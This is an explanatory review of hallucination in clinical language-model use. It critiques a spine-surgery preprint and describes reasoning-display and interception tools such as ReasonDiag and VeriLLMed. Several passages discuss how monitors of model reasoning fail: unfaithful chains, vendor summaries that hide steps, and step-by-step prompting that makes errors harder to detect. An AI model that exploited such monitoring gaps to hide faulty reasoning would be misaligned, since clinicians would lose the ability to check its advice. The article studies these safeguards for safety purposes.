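# Reasoning-chain visualisation and real-time hallucination interception in high-risk clinical work

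## What the two safeguards are meant to do

Large language models learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text. Doctors use these models for second opinions, draft notes and treatment advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them. A model used this way is a form of clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient when a decision is due. Older decision support mostly follows fixed rules, such as showing an alert when a prescription conflicts with a listed allergy. A language model answers free-text questions in free text, and nobody has written or checked the answers in advance.

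Some of those answers contain hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the patient's record or medical knowledge does not support. A spine-surgery study from Hong Kong and Shenzhen proposed two safeguards against them. The first is a reasoning display, which shows clinicians the steps the model wrote on the way to its answer, to help them find a faulty step. The second is interception, which does not rely on a person to notice the error. A detector scores how likely each statement is to be a hallucination, and a gate (a rule fixed beforehand) releases the statement, attaches a warning, repairs it, holds it for review or blocks it.

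In an invented case, a 68-year-old comes to hospital with back pain and fever, which can mean an infection of the spine. A biopsy, a tissue sample taken through a needle, can identify the germ. But the patient's record lists warfarin, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting), so a needle near the spinal cord can start a bleed that presses on the cord and causes paralysis. The hospital's language model receives the whole record but outputs "no anticoagulants" and a recommendation for an urgent spinal biopsy.

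### How a model comes to write "no anticoagulants"

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is the product of these steps:

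P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor depends on all the text before it. In the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, each prediction can draw on all the preceding text that fits in the model's window, as *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Introductions for doctors sometimes get this wrong; *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models* (Roustan and Bastardot, 2025), for example, describes each new token as following from the previous one and not from the whole sequence. The difference matters for the patient on warfarin, because the word "warfarin" was in the input when the model wrote "no anticoagulants". The model had the fact available but gave a high probability to words that contradict it, perhaps because that phrase is so common in medical notes.

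Nothing in the procedure compares the sentence with the record. Sha and colleagues point out that training a model to predict the next token makes it fluent but does not guarantee that its text is factually consistent or logically valid. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem persists in the best systems partly because most tests of language models penalise admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how existing tests are scored, and they expect little from adding more tests for hallucination.

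A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of steps before it answers. DeepSeek R1 is an example. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a study that compares its chains with the reasoning of medical experts, describes these "reasoning tokens" as thinking in text ahead of the response. The model writes them by the same token-by-token procedure as everything else. What changes is the order. With a reasoning chain between the record and the answer, the probability splits in two:

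P(chain, answer | record) = P(chain | record) · P(answer | record, chain)

The answer can now build on intermediate results that the model has written down, which helps with problems of several steps. But it can also build on a mistake. For example, if the model has wrongly written "no anticoagulants" in the chain, recommending an urgent biopsy is a sensible next step.

### Three different texts called a "chain of thought"

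People use the phrase "chain of thought" for three kinds of text, and evidence about one of them need not hold for the others.

The raw trace is all the reasoning tokens that a model writes before its answer. It can be long, repetitive and full of abandoned ideas. Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek R1 can read its raw trace.

A vendor's summary is a short description of the raw trace, usually written by another model. Several companies that sell reasoning models display it instead of the trace. The answer does not depend on the summary, which can omit a step or contain its own hallucination. If the trace contains "no anticoagulants" but the summary reads "reviewed medications; biopsy indicated", the clinician cannot see the line that most needs checking.

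An explanation on request is what an ordinary model writes when the user's prompt asks for reasons. It can shape the answer, as a raw trace can, only if the model writes it before the answer.

Prompting a model to reason step by step before it answers has given mixed results in medicine. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared 11 models on seven tasks and found significantly fewer hallucinations with such prompts in 86.4% of the comparisons. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models tested, rose from 87.6% to over 97%. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues found the opposite when GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from consultation transcripts. In one experiment, a chain-of-thought prompt had the model list the facts in the transcript and then write the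 note from that list. Across 25 notes, this produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a well-structured prompt without the listing step. The two prompts differed in other ways too, but the chain-of-thought prompt also did worse than the team's plain baseline prompt. A likely reason is that the model wrote from the list instead of the transcript, so errors and omissions in the list carried over into the note. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the size of the effect may differ in current models.

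Neither result settles whether a written chain is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. A chain can improve accuracy without being faithful.

### Unsupported text and dangerous text

Engineers and clinicians mean slightly different things by "hallucination". Engineers usually mean text that the source material does not support. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, which tests software that turns nurses' speech into notes, applies this definition literally. A program splits each note into single claims, looks for each claim in the reference transcript, and counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination, whether or not it could cause harm.

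Clinicians tend to judge an error by its possible consequences. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* limits the term "hallucination" to output that is wrong, illogical or without authoritative evidence "in ways that could alter clinical decisions". Most clinicians in its survey had encountered hallucinations. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* counts a recommendation or rationale as a hallucination if it departs from current guidelines or contradicts the case data, so advice can qualify even if it invents nothing about the patient.

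In practice, a statement can be a hallucination in one of the two senses but not the other. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* describes a study in which raters checked summaries of phone calls about heart-attack patients. In one call, the referring doctor mentioned a history of cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the model wrote down hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Raters marked the diagnosis as a hallucination because nobody on the call had said it, but they did not report such inferences as inaccurate. A doctor might well have drawn the same conclusion. Several other times, the model recorded a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. This error changes only a word or two, but it could lead the receiving team to withhold a drug the patient needs.

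Asgari and colleagues combine the two meanings. Two clinicians checked each sentence of a note against the transcript, marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations, and graded each hallucination as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those were major. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which already had its own note-writing product, and this is a reason to want an outside replication. Doctors sign whole notes, and the study found about two hallucinations for every five notes, so the per-sentence percentage makes the problem look smaller than it would in a clinic. Studies in this field variously report rates per claim, per sentence and per case, which are not comparable.

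### Invention, contradiction, faulty inference and omission

Errors also differ in what it takes to find them. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes how research on automatic summaries distinguishes "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add something the source does not contain. For medicine, this classification needs two more kinds of error.

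The error in the warfarin case is a contradiction, because the model's output was "No anticoagulants" and the record lists the drug. *CuraView* (2026), a system that checks clinical documents against the patient's record, has separate categories for statements that conflict with the medication record and for statements that turn a yes into a no. This error fits both. Asgari and colleagues counted 191 hallucinations, of which 56 were negations, the type they considered most worrying. Such errors are also comparatively easy to prove, because a line in the record conflicts with them.

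If the model had invented the statement "warfarin stopped five days ago" and the record held nothing about stopping, no entry would contradict it. *CuraView* gives the example of an appendectomy that never took place, and treats such statements as suspicious because there is no evidence for them. This is a weaker test than finding a contradiction, because records have gaps and an unsupported statement may still be true.

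Faulty inference can occur even when every stated fact is correct. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) defines a clinical reasoning error as an invalid conclusion from evidence that the model has identified correctly. For example, the model might note the warfarin but conclude that the biopsy can go ahead at once because the patient shows no sign of bleeding. Checking each fact against the record would not reveal this error. Someone has to follow the step from the facts to the conclusion, and a reasoning display should help most with this. Such errors are common among strong models. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, the physicians who audited the remaining errors traced 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge.

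Omissions are the hardest errors to classify. The model might have advised the biopsy without mentioning anticoagulants. That output would contain no false sentence about the patient's drugs for a sentence-scoring detector to flag. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* lists critical omissions as a type of hallucination, while Asgari and colleagues count them separately, which is clearer because an omission is not a statement.

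Many of the serious errors in clinical AI output are omissions. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on cases in which a general physician had asked a specialist for advice. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases drew advice that could cause severe harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Major omissions also outnumbered major hallucinations, by 286 to 84, in the 450 notes that Asgari and colleagues examined. Clinicians graded only 16.7% of omissions as major, against 44% of hallucinations, but omissions were far more numerous. A detector that caught every false statement would still have missed the major omissions.

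### What makes a workflow high-risk

A false sentence in a draft letter needs only a correction. The same sentence does more harm when there is little time to check it, when the resulting action is hard to reverse, or when the data are incomplete. All three conditions apply to the patient with back pain and fever. *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery* lists recognising urgent neurological conditions among the field's high-stakes judgements, along with deciding whether and how to operate.

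Lack of time weakens the usual defence against model errors, which is that a doctor reads every output. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review and take responsibility for every output, although the models cannot reliably signal uncertainty. High accuracy can make this review less effective, because a reader who has seen many correct answers checks the next one less carefully. This tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny is called automation bias. Model errors are common in emergency stroke care, where minutes count. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a mean hallucination rate of 33.6% for single models and 20.6% for several model agents working on the same case. Omission rates were 38.5% and 24.5%, respectively.

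False answers are harder to identify when the data are incomplete. Wu and colleagues used cases from real electronic consultations, in which the specialist has only the record, with its distractions and missing context. They calculated that doing nothing would carry a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any model tested. A gate that held back every doubtful answer would therefore also be unsafe. If the patient on warfarin does have a spinal infection, delay can also cause paralysis.

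### Where each safeguard could catch the error

With a reasoning display, the clinician sees "no anticoagulants" as a step above the recommendation, remembers or looks up the warfarin, and does not order the biopsy. For this to work, the step has to appear in the chain, the display has to keep it, and the clinician has to read and doubt it.

With interception, a detector compares "no anticoagulants" with the medication list and finds warfarin. The gate then holds the answer, or sends it back for repair, before the advice reaches the clinician. It has to hold the biopsy advice along with the false sentence, because the advice depends on that sentence. The check also depends on the accuracy of the medication list. If another hospital had prescribed the warfarin and nobody had entered it in the record, the detector would find no conflict and the gate would let the sentence through.

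## The spine-surgery study that proposed them

In the October 2025 preprint *Diagnosing Hallucination Risk in AI Surgical Decision-Support*, Chen, Wei and colleagues had surgeons score six language models on real spine cases. Based on the scores, they concluded that high-risk clinical work needs "reasoning chain visualization and real-time hallucination interception". Both terms appear in the abstract and the study's aims, but the team did not build or test either safeguard, and the preprint contains no design for a display, detector or gate.

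### Thirty cases in two rounds

The cases came from real patients admitted by spine surgeons at a single Shenzhen hospital in the year to March 2025. Ten had degenerative disease, eleven had a deformity such as scoliosis, and there were three cases each of trauma, infection and tumour. The models received everything as text in simplified Chinese. This included the imaging reports but not the scans themselves, which is a serious limitation in a specialty that relies heavily on images.

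Each model answered every case twice. In round 1 it received the complaint, the history and the physical examination findings, and had to rank the possible diagnoses and propose the next tests. In round 2 it also received the laboratory and imaging reports, and had to update its diagnosis and write a treatment plan. Three spine surgeons marked the answers in each round out of 50. Chen and colleagues later regrouped the same items into five measures. The right-hand column below is reconstructed from their descriptions and weights for those measures.

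| What the surgeons marked | Round 1 | Round 2 | Measure it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 10 | 10 | Diagnostic precision |
| At least three relevant alternative diagnoses | 5 | 5 | Rationality |
| No key test missing, tests in order of importance | 20 | – | Recommendation quality |
| Tests clinically justified | 10 | – | Rationality |
| Treatment reflects recent guidelines | – | 5 | "RAG quality" |
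| Treatment follows standard principles | – | 10 | "RAG quality" |
| Treatment suits the diagnosis and the patient | – | 10 | Recommendation quality |
| Treatment risks weighed, safer options first | – | 5 | Rationality |
| Clear, concise answer | 5 | 5 | Readability |

A separate 60-point scale covers whether the reasoning follows correct disease mechanisms, moves from analysis to conclusion, and avoids contradicting itself. The totals used to rank the models exclude this scale. DeepSeek-R1's total of 86.03, for example, is the sum of its two round scores, 43.62 and 42.41.

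No item on either scale counts hallucinations. A wrong diagnosis lowers a model's score whether it rests on an invented finding or a poor conclusion from real ones. The study therefore measured the quality of advice, and its statements about hallucination are inferences from those scores.

The surgeons' marks correlated at 0.90 on average, where 1 is perfect, but this probably overstates their agreement. Their average marks of between 6.5 and 7.1 suggest that the correlation was calculated over single items. Some items carry 5 points and others 20, so any two raters will give high marks to the same items. If two surgeons gave every answer 80% of the points available for each item, without reading any answers, their marks would correlate perfectly. The authors who designed the scheme also marked the answers, and the preprint does not mention hiding the models' names from them.

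### What the reasoning versions gained

Chen and colleagues chose three pairs of early-2025 models to compare a reasoning version with a standard one from the same company. All of these models now have successors.

| Model family | Standard version | Reasoning version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 78.56 | 86.03 | +7.47 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 77.21 | 79.36 | +2.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.56 | 80.79 | −0.77 |

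The DeepSeek difference is more than three times the reported standard deviation of 2.08 points. Chinese-language cases may have favoured a Chinese company's models over the American ones, but this would not explain why R1 beat V3.

The abstract emphasises the Claude result as evidence that extended reasoning alone cannot ensure clinical reliability. The two versions' scores differ by 0.77 points, with standard deviations of 1.92 and 1.83, and Chen and colleagues ran no significance test. If the standard deviations describe variation across the 30 cases and the two sets of scores are independent, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual cut-off of about two. The reasoning version therefore did better in two of the three pairs, with no clear difference in the third. This is a reason not to treat reasoning as a guarantee of reliability, but it is not evidence that reasoning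 does harm.

The absolute scores better support the authors' caution. Even DeepSeek-R1 earned only 72.3% of the points for diagnostic precision. Chen and colleagues call this too low for clinical deployment but do not say what score would be high enough. They conclude that no model should work without a surgeon's supervision.

### "Rational hallucination"

The case for the two safeguards depends mostly on the contrast between DeepSeek-R1's round 2 scores of 98.1% for rationality and 81.0% for recommendation quality. Its recommendation quality had fallen by 7.4% since round 1, while rationality, readability and diagnosis had all risen slightly. Chen and colleagues concluded that more complex information made the model's advice worse without making it sound worse. They call the result a "rational hallucination", meaning a plausible but wrong recommendation based on seemingly logical reasoning.

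The biopsy advice in the warfarin case would qualify, since it follows logically from a false premise. Such errors certainly occur, but the study's numbers may not show them.

Recommendation quality seems to mean different things in the two rounds. In round 1 the surgeons marked the choice and order of tests, and in round 2 they marked the treatment. If the items fall into the five measures as in the table above, DeepSeek-R1's percentages add up to about 43.5 points for round 1 and 42.3 for round 2, very close to the published 43.62 and 42.41. The fall of 7.4% would then compare two different tasks, so it probably does not show a decline in ability. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the lower totals in round 2 as a decline for the same reason, since the task and the criteria had changed.

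Their comparison of easy and difficult cases also counts against complexity as the explanation, because DeepSeek-R1's recommendations were slightly better on the difficult cases, which involved several causes, rare diseases or unusual symptoms. It scored 87.1% for recommendation quality on those cases. On easy cases the standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 86.1%, so DeepSeek-R1 must have scored lower.

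The 98.1% rationality score is also less impressive than it sounds, because in round 2 it seems to cover only two items: listing at least three alternative diagnoses in order of probability, and weighing the risks of treatment. DeepSeek-R1 nearly always did both. This does not show that its reasoning would have persuaded a surgeon to accept bad advice. The surgeons who marked the answers must have recognised the weak recommendations, because they took points off for them. Both percentages are averages over 30 cases, so they do not show how often the same answer combined sound-looking reasoning with a wrong recommendation.

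"RAG quality" is another misleading label. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. The methods section describes no such search. The surgeons judged whether the treatment advice was up to date and followed guidelines, and a model can give such advice from its training alone. The preprint nevertheless calls RAG quality fundamental for suppressing hallucinations and describes recommendations as highly dependent on retrieved evidence. Without a retrieval system, the scores cannot support either claim.

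### Three risks of a long chain

In their discussion, Chen and colleagues also argue more generally that long reasoning chains carry their own risks. They did not measure these risks, but the argument does not depend on the disputed scores.

The first risk is error accumulation, in which a small mistake early in the chain spreads through the later steps. If each of n steps is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that all of them are correct is pⁿ. For ten steps that are each 98% reliable:

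0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one chain in five would contain an error, even though each step looks very safe. With 30 steps, the probability of an error-free chain falls to 55%.

The calculation simplifies how real chains work. A reasoning model often rechecks its work, and if it corrected half of its mistakes, the figure for ten steps would rise from 82% to about 90%. Some mistakes also make no difference to the conclusion. The calculation still shows why it is worth catching an error early, before later steps build on it. It does not show that a short answer is safer, because a model that writes no steps still has to get from the record to a recommendation.

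Chen and colleagues call the second risk the illusion of validity. A long, coherent explanation can be persuasive simply because it contains so much plausible text, and a false statement may be harder to notice in it than in a brief answer. Measuring this effect requires trials with clinicians who read such explanations.

The third risk, opacity, comes from the time it takes to check a chain. At 15 seconds a step, a clinician would need ten minutes to check 40 steps. Few clinicians have that long in an emergency, and a chain adds little if nobody checks it.

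The illusion of validity and the lack of time are both objections to a reasoning display, one of the two safeguards the study recommends. Chen and colleagues respond by proposing to divide the reasoning into stages (diagnosis, choice of tests, treatment) and examine each separately. Their surgeons did something similar when marking answers for the study, but that is a different job from treating a patient. In the preprint's conclusion, they call their checklist for rating reasoning a "validated, deployable safety screen". The evidence for this is the agreement between the raters, and no one used the checklist to stop an error in care. They also did not examine whether the chains were faithful, so a stage that passes inspection may have had little effect on the answer.

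### The plan for managing hallucination

Chen and colleagues propose a framework with several layers, beginning with data. Hospitals and developers would maintain collections of spine-surgery material, including operation notes, images taken during surgery and patients' later outcomes, so that the models' training better matches real practice.

The next layer applies while the model is writing. A retrieval system would tie "each token prediction" to authoritative medical vocabularies, and a separate check would compare the output with the timeline in the patient's record. This is the closest the plan comes to interception. The timeline check could work as a detector. If the model wrote "warfarin stopped five days ago", software could look for a matching entry. The token claim is harder to understand, because ordinary retrieval only adds passages to the prompt. The model still predicts each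 token in the usual way, and its output may not reflect those passages. The plan also includes no rule for handling a statement that fails the check, and it sets no limit on delay or on the number of false alarms a surgeon should have to tolerate.

At the point of use, a surgeon would confirm every diagnosis, implant size and complication forecast from the model. Saliency maps would help by highlighting the parts of a scan or text that support a recommendation. They are a kind of reasoning display, but they show only the evidence, not the steps from it to the conclusion. If a map highlighted a line about fever, the surgeon could not tell from that line that the model's output had not accounted for the warfarin.

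After deployment, hospitals would share dashboards that record where predictions and outcomes differ, and developers would use these records to retrain the models. Surgical teams would practise with simulated cases and receive written descriptions of each model's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues also want developers of high-risk systems to train models in two stages, first on worked examples and then with rewards for good answers. They cite evidence that models trained only with rewards, or trained to copy another model, hallucinate more.

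Most of these measures are reasonable, and several would be useful whatever one thinks of "rational hallucination". But the study tested none of them, so it cannot show which would prevent the most harm.

### Does more reasoning reduce hallucination?

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which compared 11 models. Step-by-step prompts significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons, which does not mean that 86.4% of the hallucinations disappeared.

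In the test described in the paper's first version, the team added "Let's think step by step" to questions from Med-HALT, a set of medical questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Some of the questions are nonsense, and others have no correct option. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point. Writing out the reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that a question makes no sense. The spine surgeons were marking open-ended plans for real patients, where there may be no such flaw to notice, so the two studies can both be right.

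In the same version, doctors and other raters with clinical expertise checked what five models wrote about 20 published hospital cases. On the task of putting a case's events in order, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6% and the reasoning model o1 had a rate of 0.25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had a rate of 0.5%, so a model could evidently achieve a low rate without a long reasoning chain.

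The revised paper classes 64–72% of the remaining errors as causal or temporal mistakes, but this figure is somewhat uncertain because doctors often disagree about how to classify an error. When seven raters labelled the 20 hospital cases for the first version, their agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kim and colleagues also ran a survey, with 70 complete responses. According to the revised abstract, 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. They call it a survey of clinicians, but of the 75 participants, 23 were physicians and 29 were medical researchers. In the first version, they reported that only 37 people had encountered hallucinations, about half of the 70, so they must have counted differently in the two versions. Of the 59 who rated the effect of hallucinations on their own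 work, seven called it high or very high. Most respondents checked the output against other sources, which may be why so few reported serious effects.

Other results are less favourable to reasoning. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that step-by-step prompting failed on text from health records. Asgari and colleagues found something similar with consultation notes. Reasoning may help most when a question needs several inferences, and least when the task is to copy facts accurately from a long document. It can also make interception harder. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), Cheng, Su and colleagues found that an answer can remain wrong after step-by-step prompting but become harder to detect as a hallucination.

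Newer models still make timing errors. HLTH (2026), a company that runs health-technology conferences, published the results of a small test from March 2026. The patient in the test case has a dry cough and takes enalapril, a blood-pressure drug that often causes one. The cough began before the patient started the drug, so the drug cannot have caused it. Eleven of 13 models, including several running in a "thinking" mode, named enalapril as the cause every time. Stopping the drug on this basis would be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistently right, and Grok 4.20 was right only when it reasoned for long enough. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* attributes the mistake to models giving more weight to the familiar link between enalapril and coughing than to the order of events.

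A single invented case cannot provide an error rate for any model, but it does suggest that longer reasoning helps some models and leaves others just as wrong. The cough case is also unusually easy to mark, because the dates determine the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *OncoCoT* that a cancer treatment decision may only prove right or wrong through the patient's later course, so the reasoning behind it is difficult to verify when the doctor has to act.

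## How a reasoning chain is turned into a display

Several research groups have built the kind of reasoning display that the spine surgeons asked for, though mostly for students and software developers rather than doctors. Their systems follow roughly the same stages. They capture the chain, split it into steps, link the steps to each other or to outside evidence, mark the doubtful ones and draw the result. A mistake at any stage carries over into the next.

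Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, a different team from the spine surgeons, describe all of these stages for ReasonDiag in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). ReasonDiag is a general tool with no medical content, designed for chains of dozens to more than a hundred steps.

### From raw text to a graph

**Capturing the chain** is simple if the raw trace is available. If a chat product shows only a summary, no later stage can restore the missing steps. Some teams ask the model to write its reasoning in a fixed format instead of using the raw trace. This gives tidier data, but the model writes this explanation on request, and it may differ from the raw trace.

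ReasonDiag **splits** a reasoning chain into sentences and treats each one as a step. A language model labels each sentence by its role, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing or checking earlier work, and by whether it makes a checkable claim. Of the 2,030 sentences in the team's 13 test traces, 1,171 made such a claim. But sentences do not always match units of reasoning. For example, "No anticoagulants, so a biopsy is safe" combines a factual claim with an inference, so one mark on the whole sentence would not show the reader which part is wrong. If the model fails to label a claim as checkable, the software never checks it.

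**Linking** connects each step to the earlier steps it rests on. ReasonDiag asks a language model to find these premises. For the patient on warfarin, the resulting graph might look like this:

- back pain + fever → possible spinal infection
- possible spinal infection → a tissue sample is needed to identify the germ
- no anticoagulants → a needle near the spinal cord is safe
- a sample is needed + a needle is safe → urgent spinal biopsy

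No arrow leads into "no anticoagulants", so the reader can see that the model gave no basis for it. If the software marks that step as wrong, it can follow the arrows and also mark "a needle is safe" and "urgent spinal biopsy". The suspected infection stays unmarked, which is correct, because the patient may still need the biopsy once the doctors have dealt with the warfarin. But "warfarin" appears nowhere in the graph, because the model never wrote it. To show the conflict, the display would also need entries from the patient's record.

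The software can miss links too. ReasonDiag's method comes from earlier research in which language models found 90% of the premises. Two links connect "no anticoagulants" to the biopsy advice. If the software has a 90% chance of finding each link, independently of the other, it has an 81% chance of finding both. In the other 19% of cases, the advice would look unaffected by the false statement.

**Marking** in ReasonDiag relies on two checks. One searches the web for evidence about a factual claim. The other translates a step and its premises into logical formulas and uses a program called a solver to test whether the step follows from them. Both checks are deliberately strict. The software marks a claim if the evidence is absent or conflicting, and marks an inference if it depends on an unstated assumption.

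In a comparison with human annotations, ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the wrong sentences, but only 30.6% of the sentences it marked were wrong. Asking GPT-5 for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence found fewer of the errors (65.8%) but also produced fewer false marks, and 43.2% of the sentences it marked were wrong. At ReasonDiag's rates, a chain with ten wrong sentences would have eight of them marked, along with about 18 correct ones. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues accept this because a missed error can force the user to search the whole chain, while a false mark requires only one check. That is reasonable for someone studying a chain at a desk, but in an emergency department so many false marks could cause alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings.

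The web search would also work badly for facts about a patient. It could not find evidence for either the false statement "no anticoagulants" or the true statement "takes warfarin", so ReasonDiag would mark both. A clinical version would have to check such claims against the patient's record.

The display shows the result in two views. One places all steps along a line, with red arcs running from each wrong step to the later steps it affects. The other groups the steps under short summaries and connects premises to conclusions. Clicking a marked step opens the evidence against it. One user examining a DeepSeek-R1 trace about baseball statistics noticed that the model had first recalled a figure with "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established in later steps. In a medical trace, the model could drop the "probably" from "probably no anticoagulants" in the same way, and a reader of the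 plain text could easily miss the change.

Sixteen people from a local university tried ReasonDiag on two problems. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.25 for locating errors and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One complained that with many crossing lines it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which". All 16 used ReasonDiag, so their ratings do not show that it works better than plain text.

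### VeriLLMed and its map of medical knowledge

*VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to medical diagnosis. It is meant for developers who need to find out why a medical model fails but lack the clinical training to judge its reasoning. It compares the model's reasoning steps with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a disease and one of its symptoms.

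The team gave GPT-5-mini 530 diagnostic questions, with their answer options, from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. For each question, the model returned a diagnosis and one or more reasoning paths, which are medical concepts joined by arrows. The team asked for the paths directly to avoid reconstructing them from free text. VeriLLMed therefore examines an explanation that the model writes on request, not its raw trace.

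The knowledge graph is the integrative Biomedical Knowledge Hub (iBKH), which combines 18 sources and contains about 2.4 million concepts. VeriLLMed mainly uses its 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms. iBKH also covers drugs, but Xiang and colleagues considered them less central to diagnosis. This focus is reasonable for exam questions about diagnosis, but it would leave out the most important fact about the patient on warfarin.

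To compare the model's path with the graph, the software first has to match the model's wording to concepts in iBKH. It looks for an exact name. If there is none, an embedding model turns the phrase and the name of each concept into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the software calculates the cosine similarity between them. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. The software selects the most similar concept with a score of at least 0.9:

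ê = argmax cos(f(e), f(v)), over all concepts v with cos(f(e), f(v)) ≥ 0.9

Here e is the model's phrase, f turns text into a vector, and ê is the matched concept. The high threshold reduces the risk of confusing similar conditions, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes. If no concept reaches the threshold, a language model chooses among the closest candidates, using the question as context. The most ambiguous phrases therefore get the least strict matching, and the procedure as described cannot leave a phrase unmatched. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous terms can be matched wrongly, and suggest letting users correct uncertain matches.

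To build a reference path for comparison, VeriLLMed searches iBKH for the shortest directed paths from each disease or symptom in the question to the correct diagnosis. A language model then discards the paths that have little to do with the case. No doctor writes or approves the reference, and a short path through a database may differ from how a doctor would reason.

### Relation, branch and missing errors

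The definitions use y* for the correct diagnosis and ŷ for the model's diagnosis. Reach(u, v) equals 1 if the graph contains a directed path from concept u to concept v, and 0 otherwise. Links from a broader concept to a narrower one are one-way, while links between diseases and symptoms, or between similar diseases, run both ways.

| Error | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Relation error | The model steps from A to B, and Reach(A, B) = 0 | The model connected two concepts that the graph does not connect |
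| Branch error | The model steps from A to B, Reach(A, y*) = 1 and Reach(B, y*) = 0 | The model left a concept that leads to the correct diagnosis for one that does not |
| Missing error | M is in the reference path but not in the model's path, Reach(M, y*) = 1 and Reach(M, ŷ) = 0 | The model omitted a clue that supports the correct diagnosis and not its own |

VeriLLMed counts these errors for each question and adds them up across all questions. A heat map shows the developer which areas of medicine have the most errors. From there, the developer can open a single question and see the model's path beside the reference path. Solid outlines mark concepts from the question, and dashed outlines mark concepts the model introduced.

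The formulas are less strict than they look because they don't limit path length. Suppose a patient's itching comes from a bile-duct disease and the model steps from itching to eczema. If the graph links itching to both diseases, the software can go back from eczema to itching and on to the bile-duct disease. Reach(eczema, y*) is then 1, so VeriLLMed counts no error, although the step looks like a branch error. Among concepts joined by two-way links, every concept reaches every other, so none of the three errors can occur. They occur only where a one-way or missing link breaks the route, so the counts depend heavily on gaps in iBKH.

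### How developers used VeriLLMed

Two developers who had helped design VeriLLMed each used it to look for a recurring error and then tried to correct that error. GPT-5-mini had answered about 432 of the 530 questions correctly (81.5%).

The first developer looked at missing errors and found many involving fever. The model tended to diagnose an infection when the correct answer was a non-infectious disease, often an inflammatory one. He added examples of such cases to the prompt, taken from questions outside the 530, and ran the model again. It correctly answered all eight questions he had linked to this pattern, and overall accuracy rose to 84.3%. The second developer studied relation errors involving itching and found that the model favoured skin diseases over autoimmune diseases and chronic diseases of other organs. With his examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 85.5%.

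Xiang and colleagues state that these were not controlled studies. The developers found the patterns and measured the improvement on the same questions, which favours the new prompts. They also did not try a prompt with unrelated examples, so any set of worked examples might have helped. The first gain was about 15 questions, but only eight belonged to the pattern, so something else must have contributed.

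The fever result also points to gaps in the graph. The formula counts fever as missing only if iBKH has no path from fever to the model's wrong answer, yet the wrong answers were mostly infections, which commonly cause fever. Similarly, some of the relation errors around itching may be valid steps to skin diseases for which the graph lacks a link. The model may still have had both biases, since the developers also read individual questions to confirm them. But a developer who relied on the error counts alone could correct the model for a fault in the database.

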